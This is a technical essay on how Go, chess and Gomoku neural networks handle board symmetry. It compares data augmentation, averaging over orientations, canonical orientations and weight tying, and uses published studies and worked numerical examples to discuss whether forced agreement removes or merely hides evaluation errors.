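Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, work out what augmented training minimises. Because each example gets a random orientation, training over many steps reduces the average loss over all orientations. For the value of a Go position x with result z, that average is

⅛ · [(z − v(g₁x))² + … + (z − v(g₈x))²],

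where g₁, …, g₈ are the eight orientations. As before, let m(x) be the mean of the eight outputs and e(g, x) the deviation in orientation g. The deviations add up to zero, so the average loss equals

(z − m(x))² + ⅛ · [e(g₁, x)² + … + e(g₈, x)²].

The term (z − m(x))² is the loss of an invariant function that outputs m(x) in every orientation. The rest is the variance of the eight outputs, which is never negative. So for any function, there is an invariant one with equal or lower loss.

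Suppose a network outputs 0.6 in four orientations and 0.1 in the other four, and the player to move wins, so z = 1. The average squared error is 0.485. An output of 0.35 in all eight orientations would reduce it to 0.4225. The difference of 0.0625 is the variance of the eight original outputs, and this difference would be the same if the player lost.

In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) prove the general version for any convex loss, where the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses. The policy's loss, −π·log p, is also convex. If the network gives the right move a probability of 0.2 in half of the orientations and 0.5 in the rest, its average loss is 1.15, compared with 1.05 if it gave 0.35 in every orientation.

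Lyle and colleagues show that augmentation makes a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, exactly invariant if the loss is strictly convex. A neural network's loss is convex in its outputs but not in its parameters, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why training misses it

One obstacle is the network's limited capacity. Computing m(x) exactly could take a network eight times as wide, with a turned copy of the original for each orientation. Suppose the best invariant network of the available size has an average loss of 0.90, while another network of that size has a loss of 0.88, of which 0.01 is variance between orientations. Even training that minimized the loss perfectly would then produce a network that violates the symmetry. Averaging its outputs over the eight orientations would lower the loss to 0.87, but would require running the network eight times.

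Training is also finite, and small disagreements add very little to the loss. In an even position where each side wins half the time, the best prediction is 0, which still has a loss of about 1 because every result is −1 or 1. A deviation of 0.08 from that prediction adds only 0.0064. On any one example, the random result affects the adjustment to the output about 12 times as strongly as the deviation does. The effect of the random results cancels out over many similar examples, but training may not include enough examples of a rare kind of position.

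A program that picks orientations at random may not even show the network all eight of a given position. A position that enters training four times appears in only 3.3 different orientations on average.

The random initial parameters matter too, as David Wu of KataGo suggested. Turning the board has the same effect on a network's value as turning its filters the other way. Initial parameters are usually as likely to be drawn in one orientation as in another, and augmented training changes both versions in corresponding ways. If one training run produces a network that overrates the upper left corner, an equally likely run produces one that overrates the upper right corner by the same amount. The average evaluation over all possible runs is therefore invariant, but an engine normally uses the network from a single run.

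Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this for infinitely wide networks, and *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extended the proof to networks of ordinary size. The extended proof requires an architecture that favours no orientation, and square filters meet that condition.

Gerken and Kessel tested the idea on a physics problem that resembles a small board. Each point of a 5×5 grid holds a tiny magnet pointing up or down, and the energy depends on which neighbours point the same way, so a quarter turn leaves it unchanged. They trained networks on all four rotations of each grid to predict its energy. On artificial inputs far outside the training data, a single network's predictions varied between rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large group of wide networks varied by about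 0.8%. These inputs were far stranger than any legal Go position, so the 82% is a poor guide to the size of violations in Go. The experiment does confirm that the average can be nearly invariant when the individual networks are not.

A network that starts with symmetric parameters may not stay invariant during training. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show that training on the full average over orientations keeps exactly symmetric parameters symmetric. But this symmetry can be unstable, in which case a slight asymmetry grows during training. Ordinary training can introduce such an asymmetry because each batch contains only a random selection of orientations.

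They tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks started close to symmetric and trained on randomly rotated images, with an added penalty on the asymmetric part of their parameters. Under the weakest of four penalties, the parameters drifted away from symmetry despite the augmentation. Under a penalty 10,000 times as strong, they stayed close to symmetric with augmentation but still drifted considerably without it. Augmentation helped but was not enough on its own. The experiment tracked the parameters, not how far the outputs disagreed. AlphaGo Zero also used a different kind of penalty, one on large parameters, which shrinks their symmetric and asymmetric parts alike.

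### Larger networks and more data

Outside games, learned symmetry usually improves with scale. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues measured how 410 image classifiers respond to tiny shifts, rotations and distortions. The more accurate models tended to be more consistent. A larger model, more data or a better training method often improved consistency more than an architectural change designed to do so.

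Part of this result does not carry over to Go. Gruver and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to aliasing, a distortion that occurs when a network represents fine detail on too coarse a grid. A quarter turn of a Go board moves every point exactly onto a point of the same grid, so it causes no aliasing. Larger networks and more training data might still reduce the inconsistency in Go.

A network can learn some symmetry from its data even without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) describes networks that reconstruct fine detail in turbulent flow. Their equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, with or without rotated copies, because turbulence contains similar patterns in many directions. The effect was weaker near a wall, which gives the flow a preferred direction. AlphaZero, which trained without augmentation, could similarly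 have learned some symmetry from its own games.

These gains are limited. *SEIS* (2026) reports that augmentation raised an invariance score at the narrowest layer of one image network from about 0.09 to 0.18, so that layer became more invariant but not fully invariant. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on spherical images, in which larger models and datasets improved networks trained with augmentation, but they still did worse than networks with the symmetry built in.

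### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on every orientation can give consistent outputs across orientations for inputs like its training data but not for other inputs. Lyle and colleagues showed this with small black-and-white images of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a network on digits in all four quarter turns and measured how much its outputs varied when they turned an image. During training, the variation fell for new digits but rose for clothing. The network was learning to treat rotated digits alike without learning a general rule about rotation.

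Gerken and Kessel ran a similar test in the other direction, training on clothing and testing on digits. On average, a single network gave the same answer in 3.4 of the four orientations, counting the original. Averaging 100 networks raised this to 3.85. Gruver and colleagues found that their image classifiers were less consistent on test images than on training images, and even less consistent on medical images, which were unlike anything in training.

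In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether a network can transfer a symmetry from one kind of object to another. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, but left out all upright images of one digit, such as 5. The networks recognised upright 5s much less reliably than ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

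Using more angles did help, because training then included images rotated only a few degrees from the missing one. Go training can't add such intermediate angles, because the board has no orientations between the quarter turns. Full augmentation avoids the gap Perin and Deny created, because it supplies every training position in all eight orientations. But an augmented network may have no general rule to apply to a new kind of fight that resembles nothing in training.

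Self-play makes such gaps likely, because a few positions occur very often and many occur rarely. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the frequency of positions in AlphaZero's games follows a power law, and that the agents improved on the common positions first. Augmentation does not correct the imbalance in frequency, because it adds the same number of copies of each position, common or rare.

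A network can also be trained directly to give the same output for every orientation, but according to *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), image networks trained this way become less sensitive to changes of every kind, including those unrelated to the symmetry. In Go, moving one stone by one point can decide a fight, so this training could make the evaluation less accurate.

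### Choosing the orientation that disagrees most

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues studied rare positions in games. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Tic-Tac-Toe, 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the researchers could compare the network's value estimates with the true values.

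Researchers tested an agent on every legal Tic-Tac-Toe position. It played optimally with search, but its network confidently predicted a loss in some won positions. The errors were largest in positions that the search had rarely or never visited during training. They did not affect the agent's results, because good play seldom led to those positions.

To improve these values, the researchers developed value-informed symmetric augmentation. For each position in a training game, the program does the following:

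1. It makes copies of the position by rotating the board, reflecting it or exchanging the two players' pieces.
2. It runs the value network on the original and on every copy.
3. It selects the copy whose value differs most from the original's.
4. It adds the original and that copy to the training data, reversing the sign of the result if the pieces changed sides.

If the original gets a value of 0.6 and three copies get 0.55, 0.5 and 0.1, the program keeps the copy with 0.1 because it differs most from the original. Training then moves both outputs towards the same result. Keeping one copy takes less memory than storing them all, but the program still has to run the network on every copy. The copies must also be valid for the game. In Connect Four, the board can be reflected left to right but not rotated, because pieces fall to the bottom of a column.

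Grupen and colleagues combined this with letting the agent sometimes choose its move in training games using the network's values for the positions one move ahead, instead of the search. The table shows the average squared error of the value. The squared error is 4 when the network is certain of a loss in a won position.

| Game | Positions | AlphaZero | With both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
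| Tic-Tac-Toe | Test of generalisation to rare or unseen positions | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 endgame positions | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 endgame positions | 2.36 | 1.29 |

In Tic-Tac-Toe, each change alone reduced the errors, and the combination reduced them most. The figures for the larger games cover only the combination, so they do not show how much the symmetric copies contributed.

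The endgame positions also somewhat favour the new method. The researchers found them by making AlphaZero play its least likely move in 100,000 games against itself and keeping positions where the squared error exceeded 1. Another network would probably do better on a set chosen for AlphaZero's mistakes, even without an improved method. This is less of a concern in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, because three separately trained AlphaZero networks all misjudged the selected positions.

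The study did not include an agent trained with ordinary random augmentation, so it cannot show whether choosing the copy with the most different value works better than choosing one at random. It measured errors against the true values but did not report how often the trained networks still gave equivalent positions different values. The networks were small, and the agents ran only 25 or 50 simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

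### The missing comparison in Go

None of these studies measures how much augmentation reduces violations in a strong Go network. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero would not isolate the effect of augmentation, because their training differed in several other ways. A controlled test would train networks of the same design on the same games, but randomly reorient the positions for only half of the networks. Each half would need several training runs, since the initial parameters affect which violations remain. Every network would then evaluate both ordinary and rare game positions in all eight orientations. If the results from images carry over to Go, augmentation should reduce violations much more on the ordinary positions than on the rare ones.

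## Which methods guarantee invariance, and do they make networks stronger?

Training on every orientation makes a network's outputs for equivalent positions more alike but does not force them to agree. Averaging over every orientation, turning each position to a canonical orientation, and tying the network's weights all guarantee agreement. Whether these methods also make a program stronger depends on how much they slow it down and how much of the symmetry the network would have learned anyway.

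### Averaging over all eight orientations

Full averaging works with any Go network, however its developers trained it. The program runs the network on all eight versions of a position x and computes

v̄(x) = ⅛ · Σ v(gx) and p̄(a | x) = ⅛ · Σ p(g·a | gx),

where both sums run over the eight orientations g. In the second formula, g·a is the point where move a lands on the turned board. Reading the probability there has the same effect as turning the policy back.

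If we first turn the board by some orientation h, the value becomes ⅛ · Σ v(ghx). As g runs through all eight orientations, so does gh, which means turning by h and then by g. The sum therefore has the same eight terms in a different order, so v̄(hx) = v̄(x) and the value is invariant. The same reordering shows that p̄(h·a | hx) = p̄(a | x).

The proof holds only when the program averages all eight orientations. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 in four orientations and 0.1 in the other four, so the average of all eight is 0.35. A program that averages four orientations chosen at random has 70 possible sets to choose from, and only 36 of them give 0.35. The rest give other values from 0.1 to 0.6. The program chooses a new set for each position, so equivalent positions can get different evaluations.

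Averaging over a fixed set of four orientations doesn't guarantee invariance under all eight symmetries. For example, rotating the board doesn't change the average over its four rotations, but reflecting the board replaces them with the other four orientations. If the network outputs 0.6 for each rotation and 0.1 for each reflection, a position always gets 0.6 and its mirror image always gets 0.1.

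Silver and colleagues found that averaging made AlphaGo's network slightly more accurate but the whole program much weaker, probably because each evaluation took eight times as long.

### Turning every position to one orientation

A canonical orientation needs only one network run per position. Suen and Alonso (2023), in *Switchable Lightweight Anti-Symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation*, tested the idea on Gomoku, in which two players place stones on a grid and the first to get five in a row wins. As in Go, all eight orientations are equivalent. Their program, SLAP, works as follows:

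1. It produces the eight versions of the position and notes the transformation that leads to each.
2. It writes each version as a list of numbers, row by row, starting with the stones of the player to move.
3. It compares the lists number by number and keeps the largest.
4. It runs the network on that version.
5. It turns the policy back with the inverse transformation.

On a 3×3 board with a single stone in a corner, the possible lists are 100000000, 001000000, 000000100 and 000000001. The first is the largest, so SLAP always moves the stone to the top left corner.

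This method guarantees invariance because the program produces the same eight lists from any of the eight versions of a position, so it picks the same largest one. The network then receives the same input and gives the same value.

The guarantee for the policy fails when the board itself is symmetric, because several transformations then lead to the same largest list. On an empty board, for example, the network may prefer one corner to the other three, and turning the policy back doesn't remove that preference. To remove it, the program would have to average the policy over all the tied transformations.

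### What SLAP gained

Suen and Alonso first tested SLAP without self-play. They generated 11,840 positions on an 8×8 board and built about a third of them so that the player to move could complete five in a row. They trained a network to predict whether such a win existed and where. It trained on 10,064 positions with SLAP, and on all eight orientations of the same positions (80,512 examples) with augmentation.

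Using SLAP to put positions in a canonical orientation helped networks reach two chosen levels of error 83% faster on average, measured in training steps. But the best networks with and without SLAP had almost the same error on new positions.

SLAP also stored only an eighth as many examples as augmentation. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of positions that must be collected, because augmentation makes its extra copies from the same positions. When Suen and Alonso cut the number of distinct positions to 2,516, the SLAP networks failed to learn the task, while networks trained on eight copies of each position still learned it.

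The advantage disappeared in self-play. Suen and Alonso trained AlphaZero-style programs for 5,000 games each and tested them at intervals against three opponents that chose moves by playing random games to the end. SLAP's best result was 26 wins out of 30 and augmentation's was 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both methods needed 1,000 games to reach a win rate of two thirds. Augmentation first reached about 87% after 1,250 games and SLAP after 3,000.

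Training the network took only 1% to 2% of the total time in these experiments, and generating games took most of the rest, so faster training could save very little time. SLAP also added 10.8% to the time per move, or 5% in an optimised version, though Suen and Alonso expected this to become insignificant with a larger network.

Another suggested saving is for a program that reuses stored evaluations to keep only one for all eight versions of a position. This probably helps mainly in the opening, because once a game has become asymmetric, a search will hardly ever reach two versions of the same position.

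### Jumps where the chosen orientation switches

A canonical orientation guarantees that equivalent positions get the same evaluation. But it can make evaluations of similar positions differ more, because one extra stone can change which version has the largest list. Suen and Alonso did not test for this effect, but it follows from their algorithm.

Suppose the player to move has one stone on the 8×8 board, in row 3, column 4, counting from the top left. SLAP leaves the board as it is, and still does if the same player has a second stone in row 5, column 4. But if the second stone is in row 7, column 6 instead, a half turn of the board gives the largest list, so SLAP rotates every stone, moving the second one to row 2, column 3.

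If the network would output 0.30 for the new position in its original orientation and 0.46 after a half turn, 0.16 of the change in evaluation comes from the half turn rather than the new stone. A search that compares the two extra stones as candidate moves may prefer the wrong one. AlphaGo Zero's random orientations would partly average out this error over many positions. A fixed rule may choose the same orientation for all the positions searched after a move, so the error remains. Full averaging never switches orientation because it always uses all eight.

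### Mirroring in a chess engine

Choosing a canonical orientation is simpler in chess because, once castling is no longer possible, the only symmetry to handle besides the colour swap is left-right reflection. *Devlog of Leorik*, by lithander, describes a chess engine that does this. Leorik has a fast network of the same general type as Stockfish's, with a separate list of pieces for each player. Since version 3.2, it has reflected a player's list whenever that player's king is on files e to h.

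A board with eight files has no middle file, so the king is on the left half in exactly one of two mirror-image positions. Ties therefore cannot occur, and both positions lead to the same input. Leorik's input leaves out castling rights, as Stockfish's does, and has the same drawback.

When a king crosses between the d- and e-files, mirroring changes every piece's square in the list, so the program has to recompute the network's first layer. This reduced the number of positions searched per second by 10%. Even so, lithander reports a gain of 20 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 53% against the earlier version, though the post gives no margin of error. Together with two other changes to the network, mirroring made Leorik about 30 Elo points stronger.

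Suppose White's king moves from d1 to e1 while a white rook stands on h1. After the reflection, the network still receives a king on d1, but the rook has jumped to a1. The Elo gain suggests that the benefit of learning each pattern once instead of twice outweighs any harm from such jumps.

### Tying the weights of each filter

Averaging and canonical orientations leave the network unchanged, while weight tying restricts its parameters so that every layer respects the symmetry. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* did this by making every filter symmetric. A 3×3 filter then has three free weights instead of nine: one for the centre, one shared by the four adjacent points and one shared by the four diagonal points. A 7×7 filter has ten instead of 49.

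Turning the board moves each number under a filter to a place with the same weight, so the filter's sum is the same at the turned point. Each layer's output therefore turns with its input, and so does the output of the whole stack of layers. In the network's last layer, which connected every point directly to every possible move, the researchers gave the same weight to any two connections that a rotation or reflection maps onto each other.

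To measure the benefit, they trained a medium-sized network on professional games with and without tying, and tested it on about 1.3 million positions.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Average rank of the expert's move | Average probability of the expert's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied weights | 36.77% | 7.50 | 8.66% |
| Untied weights | 34.95% | 8.32 | 7.60% |

The researchers removed five features one at a time, and tying made the largest difference to accuracy. The gap was 1.8 percentage points, which is far too large to be a sampling accident with so many test positions. But the untied network apparently trained without rotated copies, because the researchers had rejected augmentation as too slow. They estimated that it would extend the training of their largest network from four days to almost a month. So the experiment compares tying with making no use of symmetry.

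In Maddison and colleagues' test, where the network trained on random orientations, symmetric filters slightly lowered accuracy instead. The two results are compatible if tying mainly makes up for orientations missing from the training data. The last layer may also explain part of the larger gain. It held about 97% of the untied network's 4.3 million weights, each linking one point to one move. Without tying or augmentation, such a layer has to learn the same pattern separately for every corner.

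A larger network with tied weights, choosing its moves without search, beat GnuGo in 85% to 91% of games and the stronger program Fuego in 12% to 14%. No version of this network with untied weights played, so the win rates don't show how much tying contributed.

### Keeping filters that detect direction

Symmetric filters cannot detect direction. Suppose one empty point has black stones directly above and below it, and another has black stones directly above and to the right. A symmetric 3×3 filter gives all four adjacent points the same weight, so its output is the same in both cases. Later layers can partly recover the lost difference from the outputs at neighbouring points.

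An older design avoids this by keeping asymmetric filters and applying each in all eight orientations. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski used it in small networks for the 9×9 board in the early 1990s, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) describes the design in more detail. Eight units share their weights, and each receives the board in a different orientation.

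The symmetry constraint clearly helped the networks play against opponents, but it seemed to slow their learning, and the researchers could not explain why. They ended up training networks without the constraint and adding it only for play. They did not publish win rates comparing play with and without it. One network trained without the constraint still developed roughly symmetric filters, and after 3,000 games it could beat a commercial program set to a low level.

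The slower learning may have been due to step size, though Schraudolph and colleagues do not mention this explanation. When eight units share a weight, they all contribute to each adjustment of it, so the adjustment can be up to eight times as large. Blair later used another form of weight sharing for Go in *Learning Position Evaluation for Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, and noted that the adjustments add up over the whole board, so even a learning rate of 0.000005 changed the weights substantially in one game.

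They also built in exact colour-swap symmetry. Black stones enter the network as +1 and white stones as −1, and a constant input changes from +1 to −1 when White is to move, so swapping the colours reverses the sign of every input. Each unit computes tanh(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the reversed sign passes through every layer, and the predicted score difference changes sign but not size.

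Blair's networks detect direction by letting some units change sign when the board turns. One type of unit adds its inputs from the left and right and subtracts those from above and below. A quarter turn swaps the two pairs and reverses the unit's sign. The weights from this unit to the output follow the same pattern, so the two sign changes cancel. With such rules, 2,310 connections at each point of the board needed only 714 free parameters in total.

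The network's playing strength was modest. On a server for Go programs, the first version was rated about 850, and a version with revised inputs and a five-move search reached about 1,050. Blair tied the weights in both versions and did not test an untied network.

### How much computation tying saves

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* generalises the approach of applying each filter in every orientation and calls the extra computation "negligible". *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* instead reports that computation grows with the number of orientations. Both are right, because they compare the tied network with different untied ones.

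A tied layer that computes 256 grids of numbers from the previous layer's 256 grids could use 32 distinct 3×3 filters in eight orientations each. It needs 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiplications per board point, as many as an untied layer of the same size, but has only 9 × 256 × 32 = 73,728 free weights, an eighth as many as the untied layer. An untied layer with 73,728 weights would need only an eighth of the multiplications.

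The second paper compares networks with equal numbers of weights. Its networks learned to predict moves from tournament games of checkers, and tying made them invariant to left-right reflection. The method keeps two copies of the board's features, A and B, which both start as the board itself. Each layer applies the same function f twice,

A′ = f(A, B) and B′ = r f(rB, rA),

where r is the reflection. Reflecting the board replaces A with rB and B with rA. Putting these into the formulas gives rB′ and rA′, so the two copies are again reflected and exchanged. After the last layer, the network adds them, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The network also has to reflect the directions of the moves.

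The tied networks predicted more moves correctly than ordinary networks with the same number of weights, and the most accurate network overall was a tied one. But they took 20% to 80% longer to train, and with two orientations they need about twice as many multiplications. An ordinary network with more weights might have done as well in the same time.

Checkers is also a strange test of this symmetry. The game uses only the 32 dark squares, and a left-right reflection of an 8×8 board moves every piece to a light square. The mirror image of a checkers position is therefore never legal, so the network gains nothing from evaluating the two alike. The benefit more likely came from small patterns, because a tactic and its mirror image can both occur if one is shifted by a column, and a convolutional network already recognises shifted patterns.

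### Does the guarantee survive the search?

An engine can evaluate equivalent positions inconsistently even when its network's values are invariant, as Stockfish's colour-swap results suggest. By contrast, *Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) proved that Monte Carlo tree search preserves the symmetry. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, looks ahead with a learned model of the game instead of the rules.

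The proof compares two searches, one from a position and one from its turned version, simulation by simulation. All visit counts and average values start at zero. Suppose they still agree for corresponding moves after some number of simulations. The policy gives corresponding moves equal probabilities, so their totals Q + U are also equal, and the next simulation follows corresponding moves in both searches. The two searches then reach corresponding positions, which have the same value, and back up that value along both paths. The counts and averages therefore still agree after this simulation.

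The argument should also hold for AlphaZero's search, because turning the board doesn't change the rules of Go, but it requires a single move to have the highest total. When two moves tie, a program that always takes the first on its list may choose moves that don't correspond on the original and turned boards. Deac and colleagues suggest choosing between tied moves at random, which favours no orientation, though two searches may still differ by chance.

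The tests of the method used two maze games, not board games. The network processes each maze in all four rotations and keeps the four results side by side, so a quarter turn only shifts them by one place. After training on five mazes of the game MiniPacman, the equivariant program earned as much reward on rotated versions of the mazes as on the originals, while ordinary MuZero did much worse on the rotated ones. The differences shrank when all the programs trained on at least 20 times as many mazes. In the second game, Chaser, a partly equivariant program kept its lead after training on 500 mazes.

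### Why leading engines rarely tie weights

AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero all let their networks learn the rotations and reflections instead of tying filters. Go programmers have known about tied filters for years. Jonathan wrote to the Computer-go mailing list that the layers from *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* sounded perfect for Go, and asked whether anyone had tried them. With these layers, a network doesn't have to learn rotations from data.

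AlphaGo's developers objected that symmetric filters miss asymmetric patterns. That objection applies to the filters in the 2014 Go networks, but not to designs that use asymmetric filters in every orientation.

For those designs, computing time is probably the main obstacle. An engine has a fixed time per move, so its developers would compare a tied network with an untied one of the same speed, which has eight times as many free weights. With little data, the extra weights are a disadvantage, because the network has to learn each pattern up to eight times. With billions of training positions, as AlphaZero had, a large network may learn the common patterns in every orientation and still have capacity left for others. This explanation fits the results from MiniPacman, where the benefit of building in symmetry fell with more data, and from Maddison and colleagues, where it fell with larger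 networks.

Chess networks have less to gain, because Leela and Stockfish already handle the colour swap almost or completely through their inputs. Tying filters to the left-right reflection would be wrong while castling is possible, unless the network also received the castling rights and reflected them correctly. Enforcing the remaining orientations everywhere would make a network misevaluate nearly every position in a normal game.

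Go engines also choose a random orientation for each evaluation, which is a substitute for tying weights that takes less computation. Tying weights would probably help most in rare positions, where the network has had the fewest augmented examples from which to learn the symmetry, but those positions decide few of the games developers use to measure an engine's strength.

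## Does forced agreement remove errors or only hide them?

The amount of error removed depends on the method (full averaging, canonical orientations or tied weights) and on how much of the original error changed with the board's orientation.

### Splitting the error in two

As before, m(x) is the mean of the network's eight outputs for a Go position x, and e(g, x) is the deviation in orientation g. Because the deviations add up to zero, the training loss splits into the loss of the mean output plus the variance of the outputs. The same algebra applies to the error if the position's true value t replaces the game's result z:

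mean squared error = (m(x) − t)² + ⅛ · [e(g₁, x)² + … + e(g₈, x)²].

The first term is the square of the shared error, which is the error of the average output. The second is the variance of the eight outputs, which measures the orientation-specific error.

A symmetry test measures only the variance, which equals the sum of the squared differences between all 28 pairs of outputs, divided by 64. The test cannot detect the shared error, because adding 0.3 to all eight outputs would change the shared error but none of the differences.

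A drawn chess position in which neither side can castle has a true value of 0, and so does its left-right mirror image. The table compares two networks on such a pair.

| Outputs | Mean | Squared shared error | Variance | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The second network passes the symmetry test, but its mean squared error is twice as large.

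The same arithmetic applies to the unclear fight that xela evaluated with Leela Zero in all eight orientations. White's win rate had a mean of 72.9% and a standard deviation of 6.0 points, so the variance is 36. A Go game with a half-point komi can't end in a draw, so White's true win rate under perfect play is either 100% or 0%. If it is 100%, the squared shared error is 27.1², or about 734, and the variance makes up less than 5% of the mean squared error. If it is 0%, the variance makes up less than 1%. Averaging the eight outputs would therefore remove the 18-point disagreement between them but very little of the error.

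This calculation measures error against the result of perfect play, which is a harsh standard because the network learns to predict the results of imperfect players. If White would win 73% of games between such players from this position, the average output is almost exactly right and nearly all of the error is variance. Averaging therefore looks much more useful for estimating practical chances than for finding the result of perfect play.

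### What each method changes

Suppose a network evaluates two equivalent positions as 0.6 and 0.0, and the correct value is 0.0. Averaging changes both outputs to 0.3. This removes the variance between them but keeps their shared error of 0.3, so the mean squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Averaging can never raise the mean squared error, but it can make a single output worse, as it does here to the one that was correct.

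With a canonical orientation, both positions get 0.6 or both get 0.0, depending on which version the program selects. A rule such as "keep the largest list of numbers" is unrelated to accuracy, so the two results are equally likely. The expected squared error is therefore ½ · 0.36 + ½ · 0 = 0.18, the same as before, even though the two evaluations now agree.

That result applies to a program that adds a canonical orientation to an existing network. A network trained only on canonical boards learns different parameters, so the identity doesn't determine its error. In Suen and Alonso's Gomoku test, such networks had almost the same error on new positions as networks trained on all eight orientations.

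Weight tying also changes what the network learns. A tied network has no variance, so it is more accurate than an untied one if its squared shared error is smaller than the sum of the untied network's squared shared error and variance. If those are 0.09 and 0.01, the sum is 0.10, so a tied network with a squared shared error of 0.08 would be more accurate, and one with 0.12 would be less accurate despite its perfect agreement. Only experiments can show which happens. In the tests on human Go moves, tying helped one network and slightly hurt another.

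### When averaging picks the wrong move

Lower policy error doesn't guarantee better moves, because the choice depends only on which move has the highest probability. Suppose moves A and B both win and move C loses.

| | A (wins) | B (wins) | C (loses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy in orientation 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Policy in orientation 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

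A program that plays the most probable move wins in either orientation but loses after the two policies are averaged. Yet the averaged policy is closer to an ideal policy that gives A and B a probability of one half each. The squared distance from that ideal, summed over the three moves, falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

In xela's position, the policy ranked O19 first in one orientation and H18 first in the other seven, so the average favors H18. If O19 is the better move, averaging replaces the one correct choice with a wrong one. Overall, though, averaging seems to correct more choices than it spoils, since it helped AlphaGo's network match slightly more human moves.

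### Errors that KataGo makes in every orientation

The best-known errors of strong Go programs appear to be mostly shared. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It led KataGo into forming a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, then captured the whole group. In one game, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and still lost a group that a human could easily have saved. David Wu suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge whether such groups are safe, and that the groups are normally very rare. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) reports that an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, also beat KataGo in 2022.

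Apparently no one has published a test comparing the network's outputs for these positions in all eight orientations, but KataGo's search provides indirect evidence. With KataGo's default random orientations, a search with 1,600 visits makes roughly 200 evaluations in each orientation. If the network misjudged the loop in only one or two orientations, most evaluations would have shown the danger. Assuming the researchers kept the default, the average output must also have been badly wrong, so the error is largely shared across orientations. It could still be worse in some orientations than in others.

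Another known error concerns the flying dagger, a complicated corner sequence. *gtp_example.cfg* has an option, off by default, to make KataGo avoid it, both because "some networks misevaluate" it and to vary KataGo's openings against programs that play it all the time. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that some lines are very difficult or outright blind spots for programs trained without aid.

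The sequence can occur in any of the four corners and in two mirror-image forms in each, so it has eight versions, one for each orientation of the board. The option's description mentions no particular corner. Stronger evidence comes from the error's return in another network. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo was trained on hand-made positions to fix the weakness. Researchers then trained a vision transformer, a separate network with a different design, without those positions, and the weakness appeared again.

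If separately trained networks make the same error, at least part of it is probably common to all eight rotated and reflected versions of the position, because errors specific to one orientation tend to differ between training runs. A single network may still misjudge some versions more than others.

Wu described a broader group of errors on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. All the strong programs at the time were known to be weak in large fights that stretch across the board and in certain unusual shapes. Both occur in what many players consider the hardest Go problem ever composed, problem 120 of the 1713 collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. As far as Wu knew, every earlier program had failed almost completely on this problem.

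Wu then trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70% of its self-play games from the problem or variations of it. KataGo received no human evaluations of these positions. It found most of the surprising moves that human experts had found, one of them only in the last few days of training. It also suggested new moves that seemed to let White win by one or two points, whereas Black wins by three in the best human line. Some of its estimates were still far off, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on the right move.

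The improvement came from games that contained the difficult shapes. Wu suspected that ordinary self-play had explored such strategies too little, and rotating the board can't add a shape that never occurs in the games. KataGo's notes on its 7×7 opening book describe a similar correction on a small scale. The book already treated all symmetric versions of a position as one, but KataGo still had "some value blindness" around one variation. The program found the error by extending the book's analysis.

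### Chess endgames with known results

Endgame tablebases can reveal errors that a symmetry test misses. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with perfect play in endgames with three and four pieces. It counted a move as a mistake if the move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, and used only positions where a mistake was possible. Haque's longer thesis version (2021), which has the same title, adds results for deeper searches. These are the mistakes that the stronger of two networks made with four pieces on the board, including kings.

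| Endgame | Positions | Network alone | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
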